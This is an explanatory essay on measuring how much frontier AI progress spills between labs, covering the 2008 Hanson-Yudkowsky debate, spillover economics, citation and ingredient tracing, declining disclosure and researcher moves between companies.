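# Measuring how much frontier AI progress spreads between organizations and how much stays inside one lab

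## The question and its origin

Frontier labs train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the best known. When one of them finds a way to improve its models, some of what it found reaches its competitors and the rest stays inside the lab. The share that spreads affects how far ahead a single lab can get and how much that lab's choices matter.

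The transformer is a clear example of an advance that spread. A team at Google published this neural network design in 2017. It processes all the words of a passage at once and learns which words are relevant to which others. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later, and every frontier lab's language models now build on it. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, combined this shared design with a training recipe that OpenAI kept private. In its technical report, OpenAI confirmed that the model was a transformer but, citing competition and safety, did not give its size or training compute or describe its data or training method. Competitors had to work out their own recipes.

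Training a model takes compute, algorithms and data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a lab uses to train the model. Algorithms are the design of the network, the training procedure, and the many settings and tricks that make a large training run work. Data is what the model learns from, such as public web text, licensed books, problems that paid experts write, or records of how customers use earlier models. Better algorithms and better data both let a lab reach the same performance with less training compute, so researchers often count the two together as algorithmic progress. They express an improvement as a compute factor. A method with a compute factor of 3 helps as much as tripling the training compute.

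A chip that is busy with one lab's training run is unavailable to any other lab, and a rival that wants as much compute has to pay for it. Any number of labs can use the same algorithm at once, but some methods help only in very large training runs, so a lab without the chips gains little from reading about them. Data falls somewhere between compute and algorithms. Copying a dataset costs almost nothing, but its owner can refuse to share it, and contracts or copyright may prevent a lab from using a copy it already has.

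### The 2008 debate

The first long debate about whether AI progress would stay in one place was between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They debated on a blog in November and December 2008, and the institute later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

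Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help to improve other tools. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself, uses them to make still better tools, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. His nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he had a skilled team working on that. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved it, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

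A few days later Hanson turned this into a list of factors that determine how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the others. The gap widens when competitors differ in resources, when past wins help bring new ones, and when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows when firms need inputs from one another, when information about their efforts leaks, and when they share standards that make the leaked information usable. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread their gains more evenly than earlier transitions, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted all the factors and added others, including how differently the competitors are designed and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. The two men largely agreed on which factors to consider but disagreed about how large each one was.

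Yudkowsky claimed that AI would at some point go through a "fast, local increase in capability", meaning one that took weeks or hours rather than years and happened inside one system. Unlike most critics, who disputed the speed, Hanson disputed that the increase would be local.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments for locality was that a small lead becomes a large one when researchers are improving the research process itself. A laboratory result that makes batteries 50 percent better changes little by itself, since somebody must still build the factory. But if the researchers were emulated human minds running on computers at ten thousand times human speed, one country might make them 50 percent faster fifty minutes before its rivals did. Those fifty minutes would be about a year of research time, in which the faster researchers could find further speedups. Yudkowsky also said this would fail if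 most of the research any group benefits from comes from outside the group, because a local advantage then "doesn't cascade much".

Yudkowsky thought that condition unlikely to hold, and explained why in a post of 3 December. Two AI systems that each see an apple for the first time will form their own internal concepts of it, which makes it hard for either to use what the other learns. The difficulty exists even when both run the same code, and it is much greater between systems of different design. The designs presented at the conferences Yudkowsky attended had almost nothing in common. Programmers writing a new AI program in 2008 had it learn everything afresh from raw examples, where a database existed, and none bought ready-made learned content to plug in. Cheaper computing would only make learning afresh easier. Changes to a system's code would face the same barrier, so improvements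 would mostly stay where they were made. Yudkowsky allowed exceptions for systems built to exchange what they learn, and for a few general algorithms that the whole field adopts.

Hanson replied three days later that new technologies nearly always begin with many incompatible styles and then settle on a common one (as AI developers have since largely done with the transformer). He added that visionaries like to start from scratch, but commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share sources. In his view, loners rarely beat established groups that can share and accumulate improvements.

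By 7 December Hanson had decided that locality was the main point of disagreement, and that it rested on the difference between architecture and content. Architecture is the few most important and least separable features of a system, while content is its many small modular parts, including what it knows. If AI improves mostly by gathering content, and developers share a common architecture, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project would leave the others behind. A runaway project would need many powerful architectural insights in quick succession. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, and thought even that was nowhere near enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered on 11 December that intelligence is mostly architecture, that architecture is mostly deep insight,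 and that a small group of programmers, and later a large supply of electronic data, could provide the rest.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had measurements. Yudkowsky argued from the variety of AI designs at the time and from the evolution of the human brain. Hanson argued from economic history and from his impression that AI research endlessly recombines a few old ideas. Their dispute also differs from the question about labs. The barriers Yudkowsky described would hinder AI systems from trading what they have learned, but would not stop a human researcher from reading a rival's paper. Evidence that labs learn a great deal from each other therefore counts against a lasting lead while people do the research, but counts for less once AI systems do it themselves. Even if AI systems traded every improvement, Yudkowsky would not have been much reassured, because people could not adopt the improvements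 and might still be left behind.

### Spillover, lag and the pool

Yudkowsky described a future, here called the local-lead scenario, in which one project moves far ahead of all others mainly through progress it keeps to itself. Testing this scenario against evidence requires defining some terms.

A spillover is knowledge or capability that one organization produces and another gains without paying its full cost. Griliches (1998), in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, warned economists not to confuse spillovers with bargains. If a chipmaker doubles the speed of its chips and raises the price by only a third, every customer gains from the chipmaker's research by getting a better product for the money. Griliches defined true spillovers as ideas that one research team borrows from the results of another, whether or not the two teams have ever traded with each other.

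The spillover share is the fraction of one lab's advances that eventually reaches its rivals. Suppose a lab finds ten improvements, each with a compute factor of 1.2. Together they let the lab train as if it had about 6.2 times its actual compute. If eight of the ten reach a rival, the spillover share is 80 percent, and the rival needs 44 percent more compute than the lab to make up for the two that stay private. If the spillover share were zero, the rival would need about 6.2 times the lab's compute.

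The spillover share doesn't measure how long improvements take to spread. An improvement that leaks after three years counts in full towards the share, even though rivals went without it until then. The lag is the time between one developer reaching a capability level and another reaching the same level. A lead is the lag between the leading developer and its nearest rival. A lab can stay ahead even if all its secrets eventually leak, as long as it finds new ones quickly enough.

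Economists add up what a firm can learn from others in a single quantity, the spillover pool. For lab i it is

S_i = Σ_j w_ij R_j

where the sum runs over every other lab j, R_j is the research that lab j has accumulated, and w_ij is a weight between 0 and 1 for how easily i can learn from j. Griliches described the weight as the effective fraction of j's knowledge that i borrows, and expected it to shrink as the two grow further apart in what they work on.

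In an invented example with three labs, each lab's weight is the share of its knowledge that the others can learn. Alder is large and secretive, with a weight of 0.2. Birch is medium-sized and publishes a good deal, with a weight of 0.6. Cedar is small and shares nearly everything, with a weight of 0.8.

| Lab | Own research | Pool it can draw on | Own research plus pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.2 | 15.2 |
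| Birch | 6 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Cedar | 2 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.6 | 7.6 |

Alder has done five times as much research as Cedar, but its total is twice Cedar's once each lab has drawn on its pool. If Alder relaxed its secrecy and let the others learn 0.6 of what it knows, Cedar's total would rise to 11.6 while Alder's stayed at 15.2, so Alder would lose most of its lead without knowing any less. The last column simplifies by treating borrowed research as worth the same as a lab's own. The pool also counts a discovery twice if Birch and Cedar both made it.

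The weights are the difficult part, because nobody observes them. Jaffe (1984), in *The Effects of Market Demand, Technological Opportunity and Research Spillovers*, approximated them by how close firms are in the fields they patent in. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, applied a later version of this method to 1,985 American firms. They measured how much each pair of firms overlaps in the shares of their patents that fall in each of 426 technology classes. Two firms with the same spread of patents get a weight of 1, and two with no class in common get 0. A firm with half its patents in chips and half in software gets a weight of about 0.71 when paired with a firm that patents only software.

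That measures closeness, meaning how much two firms could learn from each other. It is the same in both directions, so it would give Alder and Cedar a single weight even though one gives its work away and the other hides it. This is a serious defect for a field where labs differ so much in openness.

The method does show that spillovers are large in the economy as a whole. Lucking and colleagues estimated that an extra dollar of research returns 57.7 percent a year to society and 13.6 percent to the firm that spends it. They also found that research by a firm's direct competitors lowers the firm's market value by taking its customers. To separate this effect from spillovers, they relied on firms that use similar technology but sell in different markets, or that sell in the same markets but use different technology. Frontier labs use much the same technology and sell to much the same customers,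 so comparing them gives little basis for separating the two effects.

Griliches also pointed out that if every firm in an industry draws on the same pool of general knowledge, comparing those firms at one moment cannot show how much the pool helps them, because all of them have it. For the same reason, ranking frontier labs against one another cannot show how much they gain from what they have in common.

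### What moves between labs, and how to count it

Progress spreads from one lab to another through ideas, artifacts and people. An idea can spread through a paper, a talk or a remark at a party, and sometimes rivals start looking for an approach just because they hear that it works. A lab that learns of an idea still has to build it, but a lab that gets an artifact doesn't. Artifacts include code, datasets and a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so a company can use the model's abilities without understanding how its makers produced them. A closed model's outputs can also be an artifact when another developer trains on them, which the industry calls distillation, using the word broadly.

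Researchers who change labs bring tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down well enough for others to copy. In AI, this might be a sense of which experiments are worth running, or of what a large training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong. The old lab loses whatever only the departing researcher knew how to do, whereas it would still have a paper that leaked.

Each of these channels leaves countable traces. Papers cite other papers, researchers list their employers, code lists the libraries it uses, and the makers of an open-weight model often state which earlier models they built it from. Such counts can establish that something passed from one lab to another, but they are much weaker evidence of how much it helped, since researchers may cite a paper because they relied on it or only as a courtesy.

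Other measures are based on results rather than channels. One is how long rivals take to match a new model. Another is the developer effect, which is how much of a model's performance is associated with its developer after controlling for compute and date.

Economists faced a similar choice of methods. Some followed particular inventions and added up who gained. Griliches thought most highly of the work of Edwin Mansfield and colleagues, who traced 17 manufacturing innovations and found a median return of 56 percent to society and 25 percent to the innovating firm. Such case studies can be biased because people tend to pick inventions that succeeded, and a history of AI told through the transformer would have the same bias. Other economists used regressions to relate each firm's productivity to the research done outside it. This method includes failures as well as successes, but it depends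 on the guessed weights and doesn't show how knowledge passed between firms.

This last weakness is especially pronounced in measures of AI results. If Cedar matches Alder's best model six months later, the lag is the same whether Cedar read about the method, hired someone who knew it, found it independently or bought more chips.

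## Papers and citations

Papers are the most visible way for a lab's knowledge to reach its rivals. Anyone can read them, and their authors list the earlier work they drew on, so an outsider can count how often each lab cites the others. The raw counts are misleading, mainly because labs differ in how much they publish and in what they work on. The counts also leave out whatever a lab doesn't publish.

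### Building a citation matrix

A citation matrix has a row for each citing lab and a column for each cited lab. To build one, a researcher first decides which papers belong to which lab, usually from the authors' affiliations. The researcher also needs a rule for joint papers. If three authors work at a lab and one at a university, the researcher can credit the paper in full to both, or give the lab three quarters of it. Mergers need a rule too. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023, so a citation between the two teams might count as knowledge moving between labs or as one company citing itself.

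The researcher then reads through the reference lists and adds one to the right cell for every citation, normally within a fixed period after publication, since older papers have had longer to collect citations. Suppose that Alder, the secretive lab in the earlier example, has published 50 papers, Birch 150 and Cedar 100, and that the count comes out like this:

| Citing lab | Citations to Alder | Citations to Birch | Citations to Cedar |
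|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 200 | 120 | 30 |
| Birch | 270 | 700 | 180 |
| Cedar | 160 | 240 | 350 |

The table's diagonal holds each lab's citations to its own papers. These are often the largest numbers in the table because teams build on their earlier work. The researcher removes them because they don't measure what passes between labs.

In what remains, Cedar cites Birch more than it cites Alder, by 240 to 160. But Birch has published three times as many papers as Alder, so Cedar has more of Birch's work to cite. The last step is to divide each count by the number one would expect from the volume of papers alone:

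E_ij = C_i × P_j / Σ_k P_k

Here C_i is the number of citations lab i gives to other labs, P_j is the number of papers lab j has published, and the sum runs over every lab except i. Cedar gives 400 citations to the other two labs. Alder wrote a quarter of the papers those two published, so one would expect 100 of the 400 to go to Alder and 300 to Birch. Dividing the actual counts by the expected ones gives these ratios:

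| Citing lab | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | – | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Birch | 1.80 | – | 0.60 |
| Cedar | 1.60 | 0.80 | – |

A ratio of 1 means that one lab cites another as often as the volume of papers predicts. After the correction, Cedar and Birch both favour Alder. The ratio measures how much rivals use each paper Alder publishes, so a secretive lab that publishes only a few striking papers can score very high. The result therefore doesn't show that Alder shares much of its research.

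The ratios in a row also depend on one another. Birch has a fixed number of outside citations, so if it cites Alder more than expected, it must cite Cedar less. This effect is severe with only three labs, but adding more organizations weakens it. A real matrix would need them anyway, since most AI research comes from outside the labs. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, universities produced 68 percent of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11.5 percent.

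### Matching papers by topic

After correcting for volume, citation counts still depend on subject. If Alder and Birch both work on robots while Cedar works on speech, Birch will cite Alder heavily just because they share a topic.

Economists faced this problem when they studied geography. Inventors in the same city often cite each other's patents, which could mean that knowledge travels more easily over short distances, or only that industries cluster. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, used matched controls to separate these explanations. They collected later patents that cited a set of original patents, and matched each with a control, a patent from the same technology class and about the same date that did not cite the original. If citing patents come from the original's city more often than the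 controls do, clustering can't explain the difference. They found that citing patents came from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the original more often than the controls did, and that the difference faded with time.

The same method would work for labs. Suppose 1,000 outside papers cite Alder's work, and Birch wrote 150 of them. For each one, a researcher picks a control paper on the same topic from the same month that does not cite Alder. If Birch wrote 60 of the controls, its papers are 2.5 times as common among those that cite Alder as among the controls. If Birch wrote 140 of the controls, shared interests explain nearly all of its citations to Alder.

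The answer depends on how closely the controls match. Jaffe and his colleagues used broad technology classes. When Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean repeated the analysis in 2005 with much narrower ones, the excess within countries disappeared. For AI papers, "language models" would be too broad a topic, but a very narrow topic can remove part of the influence the researcher wants to measure. This happens if Birch started working on a variant of attention because of Alder's paper, and the researcher compares Birch only with other groups that work on that variant.

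### Industry papers up to 2022

Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, applied this kind of correction to 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They grouped the papers by the funders named in the acknowledgements rather than by lab. About 4,800 papers named a company, about 25,200 named only public or non-profit funders, and the rest named none.

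Their citation preference ratio for a type of funding f is

CPR(f) = C(f) / (C × N_f / N)

where C(f) is the number of citations that go to papers with that funding, C is the number of all citations, and N_f / N is the share of papers with that funding. Industry-funded papers were 9.6 percent of the total. If they had received 12 percent of the citations, their ratio would have been about 1.25. The actual ratio rose above 1 in 2021, so by then AI researchers were citing industry-funded work more than its volume predicted. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit money and 10 for papers with no stated funder. What companies published in those years evidently reached a lot of people.

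Gnewuch and colleagues also asked whether industry-funded papers mostly cite one another. The share of these papers' citations that went to other industry-funded papers was 2 percentage points higher than the average share across all three funding groups. Because that average includes the industry-funded papers themselves, their share was about 3 points higher than the average for the other two groups.

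That is a small excess. The paper's full title includes the phrase "greater insularity", but publicly funded papers and unfunded papers both cited their own kind more disproportionately than industry-funded papers did. Some of the industry excess must come from companies citing themselves, because a Google paper that cites an older Google paper counts as industry citing industry. The results give no sign that big companies learned mainly from their own and each other's papers.

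The data from Gnewuch and colleagues are weaker evidence about frontier labs. A paper written entirely inside a company may not acknowledge any funder, in which case it would be counted as unfunded. The researchers' database lacked three conferences they wanted to include, among them NeurIPS, which had more than twice the attendance of any other AI conference in Stanford HAI's 2025 figures. The data also stop in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing how it built the model.

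### Citations between business partners

Even an accurate citation count may not measure spillovers, because a firm may cite work it learned about under a contract.

*Creative Construction* (Fadeev, 2024) found that a patent's citations usually come mostly from one firm, even when other firms work in the same area. For example, one IBM patent received 218 citations, 94 percent of them from Amkor Technology, a supplier to IBM. In the technology class and year that produced the most citations, 16 of Amkor's 20 patents cited the IBM patent, while none of Intel's 122 or Micron's 101 did.

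Fadeev matched patents to records of suppliers, customers, research partners and licensing deals to see how many citations between firms came from business partners. Among companies listed in the United States, 76 percent did. The figure fell to 51 percent when only one of the two firms had to be listed, perhaps because private and foreign firms disclose fewer of their relationships. Both figures may overstate the role of partnerships, because a large technology company does business with many of the firms that might cite it anyway. But Fadeev also followed inventors who changed employers. One inventor of medical devices cited a particular patent in 15 of 16 applications at one company, and in none of 9 similar applications at the next. If citations simply reflected what an inventor knew, this inventor would have kept citing the patent at the new company.

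Fadeev's explanation is that firms patent one part of a technology and keep a complementary part secret. Competitors can read the patent but can't do much with it, while partners get both parts. For example, more than 200 patents on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia covered the apparatus, temperatures and pressures but left out the details of the catalyst, without which the process didn't work. Fadeev found some support for this in court records. Patents from lawsuits that also involved trade secrets were cited by fewer firms than similar patents, owned by the same company, from lawsuits over patents alone.

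Patent applicants in the United States are legally required to cite relevant earlier work they know of, whereas AI researchers follow looser customs when citing work in their papers, and nobody needs a contract to use a method they have read about. Fadeev's 76 percent therefore can't be used to estimate the share of AI citations that reflect a deal. But AI developers do have deals with one another. Microsoft has paid for access to OpenAI's technology, and Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic. Anyone who builds a citation matrix for these companies should mark the pairs with such agreements and treat them separately.

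Partial disclosure also happens in AI. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out how the model was trained, much as the ammonia patents left out the catalyst. A rival that cites the report may have learned little about what made the model good.

Patent citations are also slow to appear. Stanford HAI found that most AI patents get their first citation two to three years after publication, by which time the leading labs have replaced their best models several times.

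### Tracing the ingredients of one model

Another approach is to list the main methods used in a finished model and look up who first published each one. This is stronger evidence of spread than a citation, because a developer can't train a model with a method it hasn't learned.

The approach needs a developer that describes its methods in detail, which in practice means the maker of an open-weight model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one such model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024 with a long technical report. Most of its main methods came from elsewhere:

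| Method | Purpose | First published by |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Basic design of the network | Google, 2017 |
| Sparse mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each word | Google, 2017 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the parameters during training | University of Freiburg, 2017 |
| 8-bit training | Saves computing time with less precise numbers | IBM, 2018 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps values inside the network in a stable range | University of Edinburgh, 2019 |
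| SwiGLU | Improves some of the network's layers | Google, 2020 |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes the order of words | Zhuiyi Technology, 2021 |
| Fill-in-the-middle training | Teaches the model to complete gaps in text | OpenAI, 2022 |
| YaRN | Lets the model handle longer texts | Nous Research and partners, 2023 |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several words ahead | Meta, 2024 |
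| Multi-head latent attention | Reduces the memory the model needs when it runs | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| Group relative policy optimization | Makes training by trial and error cheaper | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| Balancing without an auxiliary loss | Spreads work evenly over the parts of the network | DeepSeek, 2024 |

Ten of the thirteen methods came from outside DeepSeek, and five of those ten came from Google, OpenAI or Meta. DeepSeek's own methods also built on outside work. Group relative policy optimization, for instance, modifies an algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017.

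Knowledge also spread from DeepSeek to others. The company published multi-head latent attention in May 2024. Fourteen months later, another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2, which used the same method in a design very close to DeepSeek-V3's.

The figure of ten out of thirteen describes what one lab took in, so it should not be read as a spillover share of 77 percent, which would describe how much of a lab's own work gets out. The figure also depends on how finely the list divides the work. DeepSeek's engineers did a great deal of work on moving data efficiently between chips, and splitting this work into its parts would add many more entries under DeepSeek's name. Deciding who was first also takes judgement. DeepSeek credited Meta for multi-token prediction, but in 2020 researchers at Microsoft had already trained a model to predict several words ahead.

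The list also gives every method the same weight, although the transformer matters far more than RMSNorm. A fair accounting would give each method a compute factor, but few papers report one in a comparable form. The table also has no row for data. DeepSeek said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but it did not list the sources or fully explain how it selected them. If good data accounts for much of a model's quality, a lab can borrow nearly all of its published methods and still owe much of its performance to unpublished work.

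Outsiders cannot draw up such a table for the most capable closed models. They can be fairly sure that OpenAI reads DeepSeek's papers, but they can't be sure which of DeepSeek's methods it uses.

### Falling disclosure

Big technology companies used to attract academics partly by promising they could keep publishing. In February 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that the leading AI companies were now asking staff to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

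Google DeepMind had long been one of the most open large labs. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher there told the newspaper they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

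At the conferences Gnewuch and colleagues studied, the share of industry-funded papers fell from 11 percent in 2020 to 9 percent in 2022. They suggested that companies were moving to preprints and their own websites. This move does not reduce what rivals can learn, but it makes conference-based citation counts less complete.

Other figures suggest that developers are in fact releasing less information. Of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only 4 came with fully open code, according to Stanford HAI. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training duration for several of their largest models.

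Companies also produce fewer of the most-cited AI papers than they used to. They produced 19 of the top 100 papers of 2022 and 6 of the top 100 of 2024, even though they built more than 90 percent of notable models in 2025. The actual drop is probably slightly smaller, because Stanford HAI separately counts papers that companies write with universities. Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024. The 2024 ranking may also change as more citations come in.

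Many younger companies have never published much. In a July 2026 preprint, John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford, and his colleagues looked for scientific papers from 317 AI startups. They counted a paper if its first or last author worked at the company, since those positions usually go to the person who did most of the work and the person who led it. More than half of the startups had no such papers, according to a news report by Celina Zhao quoted on the blog Roughly Daily. Some of these companies may have contributed to papers that others led. Most AI startups also build products on other companies' models and may have few research results to hide, so the finding is better evidence about the AI industry in general than about frontier labs.

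### How missing papers bias the measure

Suppose a lab publishes a fraction p of its advances. Rivals take up a fraction a of the published ones, and a fraction b of the unpublished ones reach them anyway, for example through staff who change jobs. The spillover share is then

pa + (1 − p)b

If a lab publishes a fraction p of its advances, and a fraction a of the published advances and b of the secret ones spread to other organizations, then the overall fraction that spreads is pa + (1 − p)b. A researcher who works only from papers would estimate it as a. Published advances almost certainly spread more easily than secret ones, so this estimate is too high by (1 − p)(a − b). The error grows as the lab becomes more secretive.

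For example, suppose a lab makes 20 advances a year, and rivals pick up three quarters of those it publishes and one quarter of those it doesn't. At first the lab publishes 16 of the 20, and later only 8.

| | Publishes 16 of 20 | Publishes 8 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Published advances that rivals take up | 12 | 6 |
| Unpublished advances that reach rivals | 1 | 3 |
| True spillover share | 65% | 45% |
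| Share estimated from papers alone | 75% | 75% |

The true share falls by 20 points, but the estimate doesn't change. A count of the advances that rivals cite falls from 12 to 6, although the number that actually reach rivals falls only from 13 to 9. Missing papers therefore make the share of a lab's work that spreads look too high and the amount look too low. If stricter publishing rules also cause researchers to leave for rival labs, b rises, and the citation count exaggerates the decline even more.

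Labs also hold back papers selectively. DeepMind's embargo applied to the papers it considered strategic, and a company has the most to gain by hiding its most valuable results. If a lab publishes eight improvements with a compute factor of 1.05 each and hides two with a factor of 1.5 each, it has published 80 percent of its improvements. But the eight together are worth a factor of only about 1.5, and a rival that adopts all of them still needs 2.25 times as much compute to match the lab. Measured by the logarithm of the gain, the lab has published about a third of its progress.

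An embargo also distorts the timing. If a lab discovers a method in January and publishes it in July, and a rival uses it in October, a researcher who counts from publication will measure a delay of three months instead of nine. The six-month embargo can itself add as much as six months to the true delay.

Secrecy also misplaces credit. If Alder uses a method privately for a year before Cedar independently finds and publishes it, everyone who adopts the method will cite Cedar. A citation matrix or a table of ingredients will then show Cedar as the source of the advance and omit Alder. This correctly records who taught whom, since Alder taught nobody, but it hides the year in which Alder was ahead and makes the field's progress seem to come mainly from labs that publish.

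## Researchers who change employers

An unpublished advance can still reach a rival when someone who worked on it changes jobs. Labs announce few of these moves, but most of the researchers involved keep a public career history, so outsiders can count job changes much more completely than unpublished advances. Estimating how much useful knowledge each person brings to the new employer is harder.

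### From profiles to a network

Most counts start from LinkedIn and similar sites, where people list their employers, job titles and dates. An analyst puts each person's jobs in order and records a move whenever two consecutive jobs are at different firms. The moves form a directed network, in which the weight of the arrow from lab i to lab j is the number of people who left i for j that year.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds such networks from about 535 million employment records. It counts a job as AI-related if its title or description contains any of 213 terms, and classifies each move by the job the person left. A move from AI engineer to sales manager therefore counts as an AI move, but a physicist's move to an AI team doesn't.

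Such rules can miss a lot at frontier labs. Many researchers there have the title "member of technical staff", so a keyword search will probably overlook anyone who doesn't also describe their work. Li and colleagues treated subsidiaries as part of their parent company, which hides any move between DeepMind and the rest of Google. They also covered only publicly traded companies, and their data end in 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both private.

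Two ratios that come out of these networks are easy to confuse. The ratio of arrivals to departures divides everyone who joined a lab by everyone who left it, wherever they came from or went. A lab-to-lab ratio divides the moves from one lab to another by the moves in the opposite direction. Suppose the three invented labs and all other employers exchange people like this in one year:

| Leaving | To Alder | To Birch | To Cedar | To other employers |
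|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | – | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Birch | 10 | – | 15 | 15 |
| Cedar | 5 | 5 | – | 10 |
| Other employers | 185 | 55 | 10 | – |

Alder gains 200 people and loses 50, so its ratio of arrivals to departures is 4 to 1. Birch's is 2 to 1 and Cedar's is 1.5 to 1. But Alder loses twice as many people to Birch as it hires from there. Alder's overall ratio is high because it hired 185 people from employers other than Birch and Cedar, and those people know nothing about either lab's internal work.

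The ratio of arrivals to departures also rises with growth. If a lab's staff grows by a fraction g in a year while a fraction d leaves, the lab has hired g + d, so the ratio is 1 + g/d. If one person in ten leaves each year, a lab that doubles in size has a ratio of 11 to 1 and a lab that grows by a tenth has a ratio of 2 to 1, although their employees are equally likely to leave.

Spillovers depend more on how many researchers move between labs than on each lab's net gain or loss. If two labs each hire 50 researchers from the other, neither grows, but each now has 50 people who know how the other works.

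### Where DeepMind's researchers went

The most detailed recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. It used public information compiled in August 2026, and Fortune reported the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Of the people who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 60 percent went to three competitors: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

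DeepMind was still hiring more people than it lost, but its ratio of arrivals to departures had fallen from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. The table compares Zeki's ratios with its figures for annual growth in research and engineering staff. The last column shows the ratio each lab would have at that growth rate if 10% of its staff left each year.

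| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Period | Annual staff growth | Ratio if one in ten left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% | 16 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% | 11 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% | 4 |

Growth alone would put the labs in the same order. Anthropic's actual ratio is higher than the calculated one, and OpenAI's and DeepMind's are lower, which suggests that Anthropic does lose a smaller share of its people. But the periods don't match, and DeepMind's last quarter had not ended when Zeki collected the data.

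DeepMind probably gained specialists in language and multimodal models, though they may be a shrinking share of its staff. Zeki called the change a net loss because these specialists made up 19.2 percent of leavers and only 15.6 percent of joiners. That is misleading, because if about two people joined for each one who left, then roughly 31 of these specialists joined for every 19 who left.

SignalFire (2025), a venture-capital firm, analysed public profiles for an earlier period, 2023 and 2024. Engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic. Each ratio covers one pair of labs, so neither can be compared with Zeki's 22 to 1. SignalFire did not explain whether it compared numbers of people or rates per employee. If it compared numbers, some of the imbalance exists because OpenAI and DeepMind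 had more engineers who could leave.

SignalFire also measured retention, the share of new employees who were still at the company at the end of their second year. It was 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, about 11 percent of Anthropic's recent hires left each year, 12 percent of DeepMind's and 18 percent of OpenAI's. Retention is measured on a fixed group of people, so fast growth doesn't inflate it the way it inflates the ratio of arrivals to departures.

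But the retention figures cover all kinds of employees, and only their first two years. They would not include a departure after a decade at DeepMind, and several of the best-known departures of 2026 were of that kind.

### The moves of 2026

In June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of its Gemini models, to OpenAI. Within a day it also lost John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein structure prediction system, AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. According to Zeki, 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold2 paper have now left DeepMind.

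Shazeer was an author of the papers behind all three Google methods in the table of DeepSeek-V3's ingredients: the transformer, the sparse mixture of experts and SwiGLU. OpenAI could already read those papers, but it could not read how Google trained its recent Gemini models, work that Shazeer had helped to lead. A count of moves gives Shazeer the same weight as an engineer who spent a year at Google tuning one small component. Zeki's count may also leave out some of the most senior people, since it excludes managers and executives.

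Other researchers left to start companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to launch Discovery Loop. Earlier that year David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Two other DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, had founded Reflection AI in 2024. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, hired 20 people from OpenAI before announcing a rival company in February 2025.

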